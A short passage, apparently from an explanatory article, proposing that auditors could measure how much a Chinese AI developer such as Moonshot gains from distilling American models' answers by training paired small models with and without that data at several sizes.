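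To measure the benefit of distillation, auditors would need to see a Chinese developer's training data. Few companies would agree to that, although one that denies depending on American models, as Moonshot does, would have something to gain. The auditors could train pairs of small models, one on all the data and one without the American models' answers, instead of repeating a $400 million run. Doing this at several sizes would show whether the difference shrinks or grows as models get larger. Extrapolating to the full model would still be uncertain, but the estimate would be based on measurements rather than arguments about motives.
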